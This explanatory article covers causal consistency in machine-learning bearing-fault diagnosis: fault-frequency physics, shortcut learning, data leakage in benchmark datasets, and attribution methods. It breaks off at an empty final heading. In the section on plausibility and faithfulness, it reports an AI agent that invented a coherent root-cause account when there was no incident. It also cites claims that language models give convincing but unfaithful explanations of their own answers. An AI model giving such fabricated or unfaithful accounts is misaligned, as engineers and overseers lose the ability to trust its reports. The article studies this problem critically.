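# Checking whether machine-learning fault diagnosis follows real fault mechanisms when conditions change or new faults appear

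## What does it mean for a diagnosis to be causally consistent?

Fault diagnosis means working out from measurements what is wrong with a machine, an industrial plant or a computer system. A diagnosis is causally consistent, roughly, when the grounds for it match the way the fault produces its symptoms. Engineers traditionally diagnose faults with physical models and signal processing. More recently, many researchers have trained neural networks that take in vibration, temperature, pressure or log data and output the name of a fault. These networks often score well on recordings that resemble their training data, but a good score does not show whether the output depends on anything the fault does to the machine. If it does not, the problem can stay hidden until the machine runs at a new speed, a technician replaces a part, or a fault appears that was not in the training data.

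### A crack in the outer ring

A rolling bearing has an inner ring that turns with the shaft, an outer ring that usually sits still in its housing, and a set of balls that roll between the two in a cage. Suppose the outer ring has a small crack in its raceway, the track on which the balls run. Every ball that passes strikes the crack, and each strike sets the bearing and the parts around it ringing for a moment. At constant speed the geometry of the bearing alone fixes how often this happens, as Brüel & Kjær's *Envelope Analysis for Diagnostics*, a note from a maker of measuring instruments, explains. Engineers call the rate a characteristic frequency. For the outer ring it is the ball pass frequency, BPFO, and *HUST bearing* (2023), which documents a set of bearing recordings, gives it as

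$$\text{BPFO} = \frac{N}{2}\,F\left(1 - \frac{B}{P}\cos\theta\right)$$

Here N is the number of balls, F the shaft's rotation frequency in turns per second, B the diameter of a ball, P the pitch diameter (the mean of the inner and outer raceway diameters) and θ the contact angle at which the balls press against the rings. The formula follows from the balls rolling without slipping. A ball between a stationary outer ring and a turning inner ring moves forward at half the speed of the inner raceway, so the cage makes a little under half a turn for each turn of the shaft. All N balls cross the crack in each turn of the cage.

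Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016), in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, document the geometry of the bearings they tested at Paderborn University: eight balls 6.75 mm in diameter, a pitch diameter of 28.55 mm and a contact angle of zero. These values give a ball-pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO) of 3.054 times the shaft frequency. BPFO is therefore 76.4 Hz at 1,500 rpm (25 turns per second) and 45.8 Hz at 900 rpm (15 turns per second). The rig ran at both speeds, and in a recording of outer-ring damage at 1,500 rpm the measured spectral line is at 76.25 Hz.

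The line at the impact rate is usually hard to see in the ordinary frequency spectrum of the vibration, because the sensor mostly picks up the structure ringing at its own frequencies. The impact rate is present only as the rate at which the ringing grows and fades. To recover it, the analyst isolates the band around the resonance, as Brüel & Kjær's *Envelope analysis* describes, and traces the outline of the oscillation's amplitude, commonly with the Hilbert transform. Repeated impacts appear as peaks in the frequency spectrum of this outline, which is called the envelope spectrum.

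The engineer then computes BPFO from the shaft speed and the geometry and looks for peaks at that frequency and its multiples. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, allow the actual peak to lie up to 2% away from the computed frequency. *Helicopter gearbox bearing fault detection using separation techniques* (2017) gives random slip of the balls as one reason for such deviations. For a crack in the inner ring, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus, which moves the peak to 123.6 Hz for the same bearing at 1,500 rpm, and side peaks appear around it at 25 Hz intervals. The side peaks arise because the load varies around the bearing and the shaft carries the crack through that variation once per turn. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes this modulation.

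This link between fault and symptom is about as clear as any in diagnosis, but it is imperfect. A bearing's vibration has some energy in the fault-frequency bands even when the bearing is healthy. Recordings of damaged balls often also show lines at the inner-ring and outer-ring fault frequencies, as *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) found in a benchmark dataset. Damage spread along the raceway causes broadband vibration instead of regular impacts. Decker and colleagues approximated an engineer's judgment with a crude rule that raises an alarm when BPFO and its multiples hold more than a set share of the envelope spectrum's energy. On real outer-ring damage from the Paderborn data, the rule caught 75% of the faulty recordings, and 70% of its alarms were right. A convolutional neural network caught 96%, and 99% of its alarms were right. The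 recordings evidently contain information about the fault beyond the textbook peaks, so a check that accepts only those peaks will reject some sound diagnoses.

### The causal graph, and the direction of inference

The causal graph of a bearing has four variables: the fault Y, the operating condition C (speed, load, temperature), the individual machine M (its geometry, mounting and sensor), and the recorded signal X. Arrows run from Y, C and M into X. A crack, for example, causes impacts, the speed sets their rate, and the housing and sensor affect how the signal is recorded. There may also be an arrow from C to Y, since hard use damages bearings. Lessmeier and colleagues produced real damage by running bearings under excessive load with thin oil.

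The diagnostic model predicts in the opposite direction to causation, estimating the cause Y from its effect X. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, called this anticausal prediction and observed that it is common throughout machine learning. Their example is handwriting recognition, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image and the classifier infers the intention from the image.

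Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test the direction of causation between image and label by asking whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. Deleting the 76.4 Hz rhythm from a vibration file does not repair the crack, so a label that comes from inspecting the ring is a cause of the signal. If the label comes from an engineer's reading of the spectrum, editing the file would change the label, so the signal is the cause. A network trained on such labels learns to reproduce the engineer's judgments, including the mistakes.

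The direction matters because only one of the two conditional probabilities describes a mechanism. P(X | Y, C, M), the probability of a signal given the fault, the condition and the machine, is determined by physics. P(Y | X), which a classifier estimates, also depends on how common each fault is. In an example with invented but reasonable figures, a BPFO peak appears in 90% of recordings with an outer-ring crack and 5% of those without. About 52% of the signals in the training set of Decker and colleagues were faulty, and at that rate a peak means a 95% probability of a crack. In a factory where 1% of bearings have a crack, the same peak means a 15% probability, even though a crack produces the peak just as often.

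Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In terms of the graph, C or M takes new values, or the mix of known faults changes. Castro and colleagues separate several kinds, and three of them carry over to machines:

- Prevalence shift is a change in how common each fault is, as in the factory above.
- Manifestation shift is a change in how the fault shows itself physically. A change of speed moves the crack's line from 76.4 to 45.8 Hz.
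- Acquisition shift is a change in the measurement, such as a new sensor.

Castro and colleagues say that correcting a manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about the form of the change. For the bearing, physics provides such an assumption. The BPFO formula predicts where the line will move, but not how strong it will be or how a different housing will resonate.

With the Paderborn bearing geometry, different faults can also produce nearly the same frequency at different speeds. An inner-ring crack at 900 rpm produces a spectral line at 74.2 Hz, within 3% of the frequency an outer-ring crack produces at 1,500 rpm. A network trained only at 1,500 rpm might learn to associate a line near 76 Hz with the outer ring. That line is a real effect of the outer-ring fault at 1,500 rpm, but at 900 rpm the network could mistake an inner-ring crack for an outer-ring one.

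An unseen fault is a new value of Y, a fault type with no examples in the training data. In the Paderborn dataset, both the accelerated lifetime tests and the artificial damage affected only the inner and outer rings, never a ball, so a cracked ball is an unseen fault for a network trained on it. If the network's only possible outputs are "healthy", "inner ring" and "outer ring", all of them are wrong. More data from the known faults will not help, because P(X | Y) for the new value would still be missing. Handling the new fault requires either physical knowledge of it or a model of normal behaviour. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) notes that the second approach needs no separate model of each potential fault.

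Whether a test involves a shift or an unseen fault depends on how finely the labels divide the faults. Decker and colleagues trained on outer rings with artificial damage (drilled holes, engraved pits and sharp trenches) and tested on rings that had worn out. This is a shift because the label "outer-ring damage" covers both. If the labels had distinguished trenches from fatigue pits, the same test would have involved an unseen fault.

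### "Causal features" are effects

In the graph above, no feature of X can be a cause of Y, although papers on fault diagnosis often claim to extract "causal features". The line at 76.4 Hz is a symptom of the crack in the ring. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) makes the same point about brain scans, whose pixel patterns are symptoms of a neurological disease, just as a tremor in an accelerometer trace is a symptom of Parkinson's disease.

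The literature sometimes confuses the causes of a fault with its effects. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Disentanglement Hidden Markov Model for Fault Diagnosis*, split a vibration signal into a fault-relevant and a fault-irrelevant part and predict the fault from the former. Their graph runs from the raw signal to the two parts and from the fault-relevant part to the fault type. This is a fine description of what the network computes, and they do define the fault variable as the predicted status. But they also present the graph as the causal relations in the bearing system, and write that the fault-relevant factor "captures the essential cause of the failure". The causes of a bearing failure are things like overload, poor lubrication and debris, whereas their network, if it works as intended, isolates the part of the signal that the fault produced.

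Causal features are appealing partly because they are expected to stay stable when conditions change. Schölkopf and colleagues derive this stability for models that predict an effect from its cause, where the relation should survive a change in the input distribution because the mechanism does not depend on that distribution. Diagnosis instead infers the fault from its effects, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many classifiers also turned out to use effects as inputs. An effect of the fault can move whenever C or M changes, as the BPFO line does, so calling a feature "causal" does not guarantee that it will hold at a new speed. A better description would be "features that the fault produces", together with the conditions under which it produces them.

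### Inputs, features and explanations

People who call a diagnosis causally consistent may mean that any one of three different things fits the crack's mechanism.

It is easiest to check which inputs the model depends on. If the output changes when an experimenter removes the impacts from the recording, but not when they remove something unrelated, the model's dependence fits the fault mechanism at that operating point. The model may instead depend on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but that the fault does not produce.

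Learned features are the internal quantities that a network computes on the way to its answer. A network can depend on the right part of the signal and still encode it badly, like the one that stored "near 76 Hz". A feature that fits the mechanism would track the ratio of the line's frequency to the shaft frequency, which is 3.054 for this bearing. To do that, the network needs the shaft speed, either as an input or from the signal. *Causal Consistency Network* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "causal consistency" in the name of a method for diagnosing bearings across several machines. *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis* (2025) describes that method as learning causal features with machines and conditions jointly.

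A diagnosis may also come with an explanation, such as a heat map over the spectrum, a ranked list of sensors, or a paragraph of prose if a language model makes the diagnosis. The explanation can cite the ball-pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO), calculate it correctly and trace the path from crack to sensor, even if the model based its label on something else. A physically correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the right inputs or features.

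### Correct, plausible, faithful

Judging explanations requires distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) does for language processing. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Whether the label is correct is a third question. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or accompanying a correct label, and each of the other two properties can also occur alone.

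A correct label can come with an unconvincing explanation. Decker and colleagues show a heat map over the raw vibration signal of a fault that their network had correctly detected. The highlighted instants are scattered, and an engineer could hardly infer a reason for the diagnosis from them. Looking at such a map cannot establish whether it faithfully reflects how the network reached its decision.

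A convincing explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis. *Causely* (2026), a benchmark study of the product of the same name and therefore not a disinterested source, tested AI agents on finding the root cause of incidents in cloud software. In one run there was no incident, but the agent used stale data to build a coherent account that traced connection errors in the checkout logs to another component's restart 74 minutes earlier. An explanation can also be convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a text generator trained on human-written explanations produces the reasons for another model's decisions, with nothing tying its text to what that model did. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that large language models also tend to give convincing but unfaithful explanations of their own answers, and attributes this to how developers train them.

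An explanation can be faithful without having the other two properties. Suppose a network classifies a healthy bearing as cracked because of the hum of a cooling fan, and a heat map marks the fan's frequency. The diagnosis is wrong and an engineer would find the reason absurd, but the heat map correctly shows what the network relied on. This makes it more useful for fixing the network than a plausible but false explanation based on BPFO.

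Experts cannot certify that an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures only an explanation's plausibility, since people who already understood the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these explanations, even though none reflects the model's reasoning. Similarly, an engineer who recognises a highlighted peak at the outer-race fault frequency (BPFO) has confirmed that the explanation agrees with bearing physics, which is useful, but not that the network used that peak to reach its diagnosis.

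Jacovi and Goldberg also think researchers should ask how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so it will be inaccurate for some inputs. For a bearing network, the range of inputs would include speed, since a method that works well at 1,500 rpm may not at 900. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody observes a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from task to task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

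### A working definition

"Causal consistency" has no agreed meaning. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for a relation between two causal models of the same system, such as a detailed one and a coarse one, that agree on what interventions would do. *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) calls a probabilistic model causally consistent for a particular causal question if the model contains what the formal rules of causal inference require to answer it. In the older tradition of "consistency-based" diagnosis, a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would remove the logical contradiction between a system's description and its observed behaviour. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects that tradition to modern accounts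 of causation. None of these definitions quite addresses whether a neural network's diagnosis, such as a cracked outer ring, follows the real fault mechanism.

For an engineer, a diagnosis is causally consistent when the evidence and reasoning behind it match a mechanism by which the named fault could produce the observed data. The evidence must be faithful, meaning that the model actually used it to reach the diagnosis. Matching a mechanism is also a stricter standard than plausibility, which *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats as dependent on the user's knowledge and bias. A mechanism can be checked against quantities that don't depend on the user, such as the ball pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO) for a given bearing at a given speed.

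A causally consistent diagnosis names a fault that could have produced the symptoms, but that fault may not be the actual cause. Inferring a fault from its symptoms is abduction, which uses an implication backwards. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) gives the example of proposing Covid-19 when a patient is breathless, because Covid-19 implies breathlessness. Other illnesses also cause breathlessness. Similarly, a damaged ball can also produce a spectral line at BPFO, so a network that infers an outer-ring crack from that line may be causally consistent and still wrong.

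## Can a model be accurate without using the fault mechanism?

A diagnostic model can classify almost every test recording correctly by relying on a shortcut, as long as the shortcut correlates with the fault label in both the training and test data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts that exist in the world from those that arise in data collection. Its example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The background is a shortcut in the world because waterbirds appear more often in front of water. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, the classifier can use that too, but only within that collection.

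Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but had learned to respond to slight changes in the questioner's face. He could not answer when the face was hidden. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report a similar case in an image classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a source tag, which had gone unnoticed among the 9,963 images. An attribution method's heat map highlighted the tag instead of the horse. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse, and when they added one to a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from car to horse. A deep neural network that also scored very well on horses hardly reacted when the tag was removed, so the test scores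 did not show which model relied on it.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it rewards correct labels, whatever feature they come from. According to the survey, networks tend to use a shortcut when it is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant features. In one of its industrial examples, a model predicted the quality of sheet-metal products mainly from production speed, although quality depended on the forces applied to the metal.

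### One bearing for each fault

The best-documented case in fault diagnosis involves the field's most widely used benchmark, the Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) bearing dataset. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes how the experimenters made it. They used electrical discharges to cut pits 7, 14, 21 or 28 thousandths of an inch across (0.18 to 0.71 mm) into the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball of a bearing. They then installed the bearing at one end of an electric motor and recorded about ten seconds of vibration at each of four loads, from zero to three horsepower.

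For the three smaller pit sizes, which most of the work below uses, this gives 18 faulty bearings, one for each combination of fault type, pit size and end of the motor. There is only one pair of healthy bearings. Each faulty bearing therefore has the same label at every load. In the causal graph, the signal X depends on both the individual machine M and the fault Y, and here M determines Y. A network that can identify the bearing from any trace it leaves in the signal can therefore predict the label.

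Two common ways of dividing the data let a model be accurate without using the fault mechanism. Researchers usually cut each recording into short segments, because ten seconds at 12,000 samples per second is far more than a network needs. If they shuffle the segments before dividing them, the test set contains segments from the same recordings the network trained on. Dividing by load avoids that overlap. For example, a network might train on recordings at one horsepower and be tested on those at two and three. This is still not a fair test of changed operating conditions, because the bearing in the two-horsepower recording is the same physical object, with the same pit, that the network saw with its label at one horsepower.

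Both are forms of data leakage, a false link between input and label that comes from the way researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, recommend a bearing-wise split, in which all recordings of a bearing go into either training or testing. They make an exception for a bearing that is healthy in training and damaged in testing. A network that recognised the bearing would predict the wrong label, so the exception makes the test harder. It also matches the usual situation in a factory, where a bearing starts out healthy and cracks later.

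Vieira and colleagues first show the effect in a simulation, where they know exactly how much the fault evidence is worth. Each simulated bearing has three features that respond weakly to a fault and one strong feature that belongs to that bearing alone. A fault raises each of its three features by 1.5, against random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible rule that uses only the fault features averages the three and compares the result with 0.75. Its accuracy is

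$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \approx 90.3\%$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new samples from the training bearings, logistic regression scored above this ceiling, which it could only do by using the bearings' identities. A small decision tree looked worse on that test. On samples from new bearings the tree did better, once training included at least four bearings. Leakage had not only raised the scores but also made the worse model look like the better one.

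### Keeping the model fixed

Tests on real data had already found large drops in accuracy. Rosa and colleagues cite an experiment by Hendriks and colleagues (2022) in which networks reached 95% accuracy when the CWRU data were divided by load and 53% when the data were divided by pit size. Dividing by pit size ensures that no faulty bearing is in both the training and test sets. But it also leaves a network trained on one pit size with recordings of only six faulty bearings, while a network trained on one load has recordings of all 18. The network trained on one pit size might do worse simply because its training data are less varied.

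The variety of bearings in the training data matters a great deal. Rosa and colleagues measured performance with the macro AUROC, which is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, averaged over fault types. For one fault type, the AUROC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random sample with the fault than to a random sample without it, so guessing yields 50% and perfect ranking 100%. When they trained on a third of the faulty bearings instead of two thirds, the macro AUROC fell from 91.1% to 79.8%. When they kept all the training bearings but used only half of each recording, it fell only to 90.4%. If a comparison changes the number of training bearings along with the split, the effect of less variety could therefore be mistaken for leakage.

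Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a network once and changing only the test set. They sorted the CWRU recordings of faults at the motor's drive end into twelve groups, one for each combination of three pit sizes and four loads. Each group holds three recordings, one each of an inner-ring, outer-ring and ball fault. They trained a convolutional network called WDCNN on one group, then tested it separately on the same three bearings at the other loads and on the bearings with other pit sizes. They repeated this for every group.

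With the frequency spectrum as input, the macro AUROC was 99.96% on the familiar bearings and 64.34% on the others. AUROC is not accuracy. Guessing gives 50%, so the second score is only about 14 points better than chance. The network's limited training cannot account for the gap, because both tests used the same trained network. But training on only three bearings does help explain why the lower score is so low.

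Vieira and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the Paderborn bearings with real damage, training on three of the four operating conditions. The table gives the macro AUROC they report for three forms of input.

| Test recordings | Raw signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU, same bearings at other loads | 100.00% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| CWRU, other bearings | 63.17% | 64.34% | 63.89% |
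| Paderborn, same bearings under another condition | 86.88% | 92.27% | 87.79% |
| Paderborn, other bearings | 54.25% | 61.25% | 76.98% |

The gap on the Paderborn data is smallest when the input is the envelope spectrum. Vieira and colleagues suggest that specialised inputs like this may reduce memorisation. The CWRU results don't support that idea, though three training recordings may have been too few for any input to help.

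Leakage between bearings had a smaller effect on a third dataset, from the University of Ottawa, where it raised the score on the frequency spectrum from 90.21% to 94.15%. Only part of that test set came from the training bearings. The Ottawa team had also recorded every bearing while it was healthy, so a bearing's identity did not determine its label.

### What did the network recognise?

The fixed-model experiment shows that the near-perfect scores depended on something that came with the particular bearings, but it doesn't identify what. It might be the bearing's exact geometry or the way it sat in its housing. The CWRU experimenters had to take apart and reassemble the rig to change a bearing, so each faulty bearing was tested in a different assembly. Rosa and colleagues cite an earlier signal-processing study by Smith and Randall, who found that the way the rig was assembled seemed to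 affect diagnosis more than the size of the pit did.

The network may also have learned to recognise the individual pit. A pit's shape and depth produce a particular pattern of ringing, which is a real effect of the fault. A network that relied on this pattern would not be using a shortcut in the strict sense, but it would be recognising one pit instead of outer-ring damage in general. This is hard to rule out in the CWRU experiment because the unfamiliar bearings all had pits of a different size. The Paderborn damage came from wear and had no set sizes, but it also differed from bearing to bearing.

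The textbook mechanism may have played only a small part in the networks' accuracy in the experiment by Vieira and colleagues. Smith and Randall judged certain CWRU recordings, including the drive-end recordings of 0.014-inch pits in the inner and outer rings, difficult or impossible to diagnose with three established techniques. The networks nevertheless labelled such recordings almost perfectly after training on the same bearings at another load. They may have found fault evidence that the established techniques missed, but if so, it is odd that so little of it helped them diagnose other bearings.

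Vieira and colleagues also identified the internal features with the greatest weight in the decisions of one network, which was trained on the raw signals from the smallest pits at one load. For any one bearing, these features changed little across the loads, but they took inconsistent values in other bearings with inner-ring or outer-ring damage. The network's performance on unfamiliar bearings still varied by fault type, which an average would have hidden. Its AUROC was 94.8% for inner-ring faults, 78.7% for ball faults and 53.9% for outer-ring faults, so something it had learned about inner-ring damage evidently carried over.

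### How many published results are affected?

Most studies in this literature use leaky data splits. *An experimental methodology to evaluate machine learning methods for fault diagnosis* (2021) described most experimental designs in the field as biased, partly because test sets reused patterns from training. Vieira and colleagues, citing earlier reviews, report that 40 of 41 studies published on the CWRU data between 2008 and 2020 had designs open to this bias. They also report that only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously.

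The 55 works counted in *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (Wheat, Mohrenschildt and colleagues, 2024) all used the Paderborn data. Wheat and colleagues judge that six handle leakage properly and that ten of the other 49 are likely to be affected, so the count does not prove leakage in all 49. In their experiments, accuracy fell by over 40% depending on how the data were split.

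Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not describe its split. None described a bearing-wise split. Five reported a score of 100%, and the lowest reported figure was "above 94%". The sample is small, and the team drew only ten of the papers at random, all from a single journal.

A label such as "leakage-safe" also needs checking. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, by Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, uses the CWRU and Paderborn data and never splits a recording between training and testing. This prevents leakage between segments of the same recording, but does not by itself stop a bearing from appearing in training at one load and in testing at another. The paper reports that some of its six test scenarios are almost solved and others are much harder.

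### Success on new bearings

Training on more bearings makes memorisation less useful, because a feature peculiar to one bearing doesn't help the network classify the others. Vieira and colleagues tested this on the Ottawa data, which has five bearings for each fault type. They trained networks on one to four of the five, adjusting the length of training so that each network processed about the same number of samples. Scores on the remaining bearings rose with the number of training bearings, as they did on the Paderborn data and two other datasets. With three training bearings per fault type and tuned settings, the network reached 93.12% on new Ottawa bearings.

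That is a good result, but it does not prove that the network used the fault mechanism. Vieira and colleagues point out that splitting the data by bearing cannot remove a flaw shared by all the recordings of faulty bearings. Suppose a laboratory records its healthy bearings in the morning and its damaged ones in the afternoon, when a pump is running next door. The network can then identify the damaged bearings by the pump's hum, even if every test bearing is new to it.

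A model may not use the right measurements even when they are among its inputs. Vieira and colleagues trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on the strength of the envelope spectrum at the bearing's fault frequencies and their multiples. On a bearing-wise split of the CWRU data, the forest reached 85.06%, against 74.51% for the best version of the neural network. This fits the idea that mechanism-based inputs help when there are few training bearings. But the forest also received general statistics, such as overall vibration strength, and its score does not show which inputs it relied on. On the Ottawa data, the network scored higher, at 93.12% against 85.58% for the forest.

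Scores on new bearings can also be hard to reproduce. Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy on the Paderborn data, apparently using a strict bearing-wise split, but Vieira and colleagues could not obtain that result in their own experiments.

One recommendation for a model that will run on new machines is to keep all data from some machines out of training and test the model on those. This would reveal whether the model relies on noise from the pump, provided the held-out machines stood in a quieter building. It would not reveal reliance on a laboratory practice applied to every machine, such as always using one sensor for damaged bearings and another for healthy ones.

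## How can one see which evidence a model used?

Testing a network on unfamiliar machines can show that it learned the wrong thing, but not what it learned instead. Attribution methods are meant to identify this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to a single prediction. An engineer can then check whether the fault produces the high-scoring parts. This works only if the scores accurately reflect how the network made the prediction and the engineer can recognise what the scored parts represent. Neither is easy to achieve with vibration signals.

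### Dividing the credit for a prediction

The simplest score for an input is the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes when that input changes slightly. Gradients fail when a network is very confident, because small changes then hardly move the output, even if they affect the feature that produced the confidence. In *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, Mey and Neufeld (2022) encountered this problem with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight a network's internal feature maps. They trained their networks towards outputs of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, so that some gradient always remained.

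Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence, to the actual input x. If f is the network's output, input i receives the score

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

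The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so together they account for the whole difference between the two outputs.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n inputs, which form the set U, and v(S) is the output when the network has only the inputs in the subset S. Input i receives

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

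This is the average amount that input i contributes when the inputs are added in random order. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP, the usual machine-learning version of this method, replaces them with values from other data and averages the outputs, as Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *CS-SHAP* (2025).

A small invented example shows how Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ. Suppose a detector's fault score is f = 2p + ph², where p is the height of the spectral peak at BPFO, the outer-ring fault frequency, and h is the height of the peak at twice that frequency. A recording has p = 1 and h = 2, which gives a score of 6, and the baseline has no peaks. Shapley values average each peak's contribution over the two orders in which the peaks can be added. If p is added first, it contributes 2 and h then contributes 4. If h is added first, it contributes nothing, because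 it affects the score only in combination with p, and p then contributes all 6. The averages are 4 for p and 2 for h. Integrated Gradients raises both peaks from zero together and gives 3.33 for p and 2.67 for h. Both methods divide the same total of 6, but they split the ph² term differently. Both give zero to an input that is not in the formula, such as the hum of a fan.

The baseline matters more than the choice between these methods. If a typical healthy bearing has p = 1 and h = 0, an engineer might prefer to use those values as the baseline. The detector's score then rises from 2 to 6, and both methods assign the entire increase to h. An attribution always explains the difference between a recording and a baseline, so it means little to a reader who doesn't know the baseline.

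### Scores on a raw signal

Many diagnostic networks take in the raw vibration signal, and an attribution method then scores individual samples. Decker and colleagues cut the Paderborn recordings into signals of 16,000 samples, each a quarter of a second long. At 1,500 rpm, a crack in the outer ring of these bearings causes an impact about every 838 samples, or 19 impacts per signal. The evidence for the crack is the regular spacing of these impacts, which no single sample can show. Even a perfectly faithful heat map can therefore only mark moments in the signal, and the engineer has to work out whether the marks are evenly spaced.

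Noise makes this harder. The impacts also start at a different moment in each recording, so the engineer cannot average many maps. Chen and colleagues applied SHAP to individual time samples in a simulation where they had put the impacts into the signal. Some impacts received high scores, but the researchers judged that the result offered no meaningful insight.

Training a network on spectra would avoid the problem, but it would produce a different network, and an explanation of that network would not apply to the one already in use.

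### The same network with a different input

Decker and colleagues keep the trained network and change what its inputs mean. They use the envelope spectrum, because this is where engineers look for a bearing fault. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the Hilbert transform H(x) of the signal x and form the complex signal x + iH(x). Its magnitude is the envelope and its angle is the phase. Multiplying the envelope by the cosine of the phase gives back x exactly.
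2. Take the Fourier transform F of the envelope. The result, z, is the envelope spectrum. Keep the phase separately as a remainder, r.
3. Write down the way back from z and r to the signal: x = F⁻¹(z) cos(r).
4. Put this reverse step in front of the trained network f, which gives

$$\tilde f(z; r) = f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)\cos(r)\big)$$

They call the pair of transformations a domain mapping. The extended network gives the same output as the original for every recording, but takes the components of the envelope spectrum as input. As long as r stays fixed, the added step is linear and works like one more layer at the front of the network. Attribution methods for neural networks can therefore score the components of z without retraining the network.

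A 3,000 Hz tone that grows and fades 76.4 times a second roughly imitates a cracked outer ring at 1,500 rpm. Its envelope spectrum has a constant part and a line at 76.4 Hz, while the phase contains the 3,000 Hz ringing. If an experimenter deletes the line and converts the result back to a waveform, the network receives a steady 3,000 Hz tone. Any change in the network's output then measures how much it relied on the 76.4 Hz rhythm.

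The drawback of this arrangement is that it assigns no score to the phase. A network might recognise a particular bearing by the frequency at which its housing rings, as a network in the leakage experiments could have done. That frequency is encoded mostly in the phase, so a heat map over the envelope spectrum cannot show it.

### Measuring alignment with an engineer's evidence

To summarise such a heat map in one number, Decker and colleagues ask how much of the attribution lies at the frequencies an engineer would check. Let φ be the list of scores over the envelope spectrum and I the set of positions at BPFO and its multiples. The informative attribution share (IAS) is

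$$\text{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i\in I}|\varphi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\varphi_i|}$$

The set I is tiny compared with the whole spectrum, so many small, noisy scores elsewhere can push the share down. They therefore add an informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR), which squares the scores and so gives the large ones more weight:

$$\text{ISNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in I}\varphi_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I}\varphi_i^2}$$

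Suppose the scores at two fault frequencies are 6 and −2, and the scores at twelve other frequencies are 1 each. The IAS is 8/20, or 40%, which suggests that most of the attribution is in the wrong place. The ISNR is 10 log₁₀(40/12), or 5.2 decibels, and a positive value means that the fault frequencies outweigh the others. Both measures ignore the sign of a score. The −2 means that a peak at a fault frequency counted against a fault, contrary to engineering knowledge, yet it raises both measures as much as +2 would.

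In the experiment, the frequency set I consists of BPFO and ten harmonics, with a tolerance of 2% on either side. At 1,500 rpm, this is about 200 Hz of a spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz, so a network whose scores were spread evenly across the spectrum would have an IAS of about 0.6%. An IAS that looks low can therefore be far above chance. Comparisons between speeds need more care because a quarter-second signal yields only one spectral value every 4 Hz. At 900 rpm, the window around the first BPFO peak runs from 44.9 to 46.7 Hz, so it contains no spectral value unless the researchers padded the signals or interpolated the spectrum.

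### The Paderborn experiment

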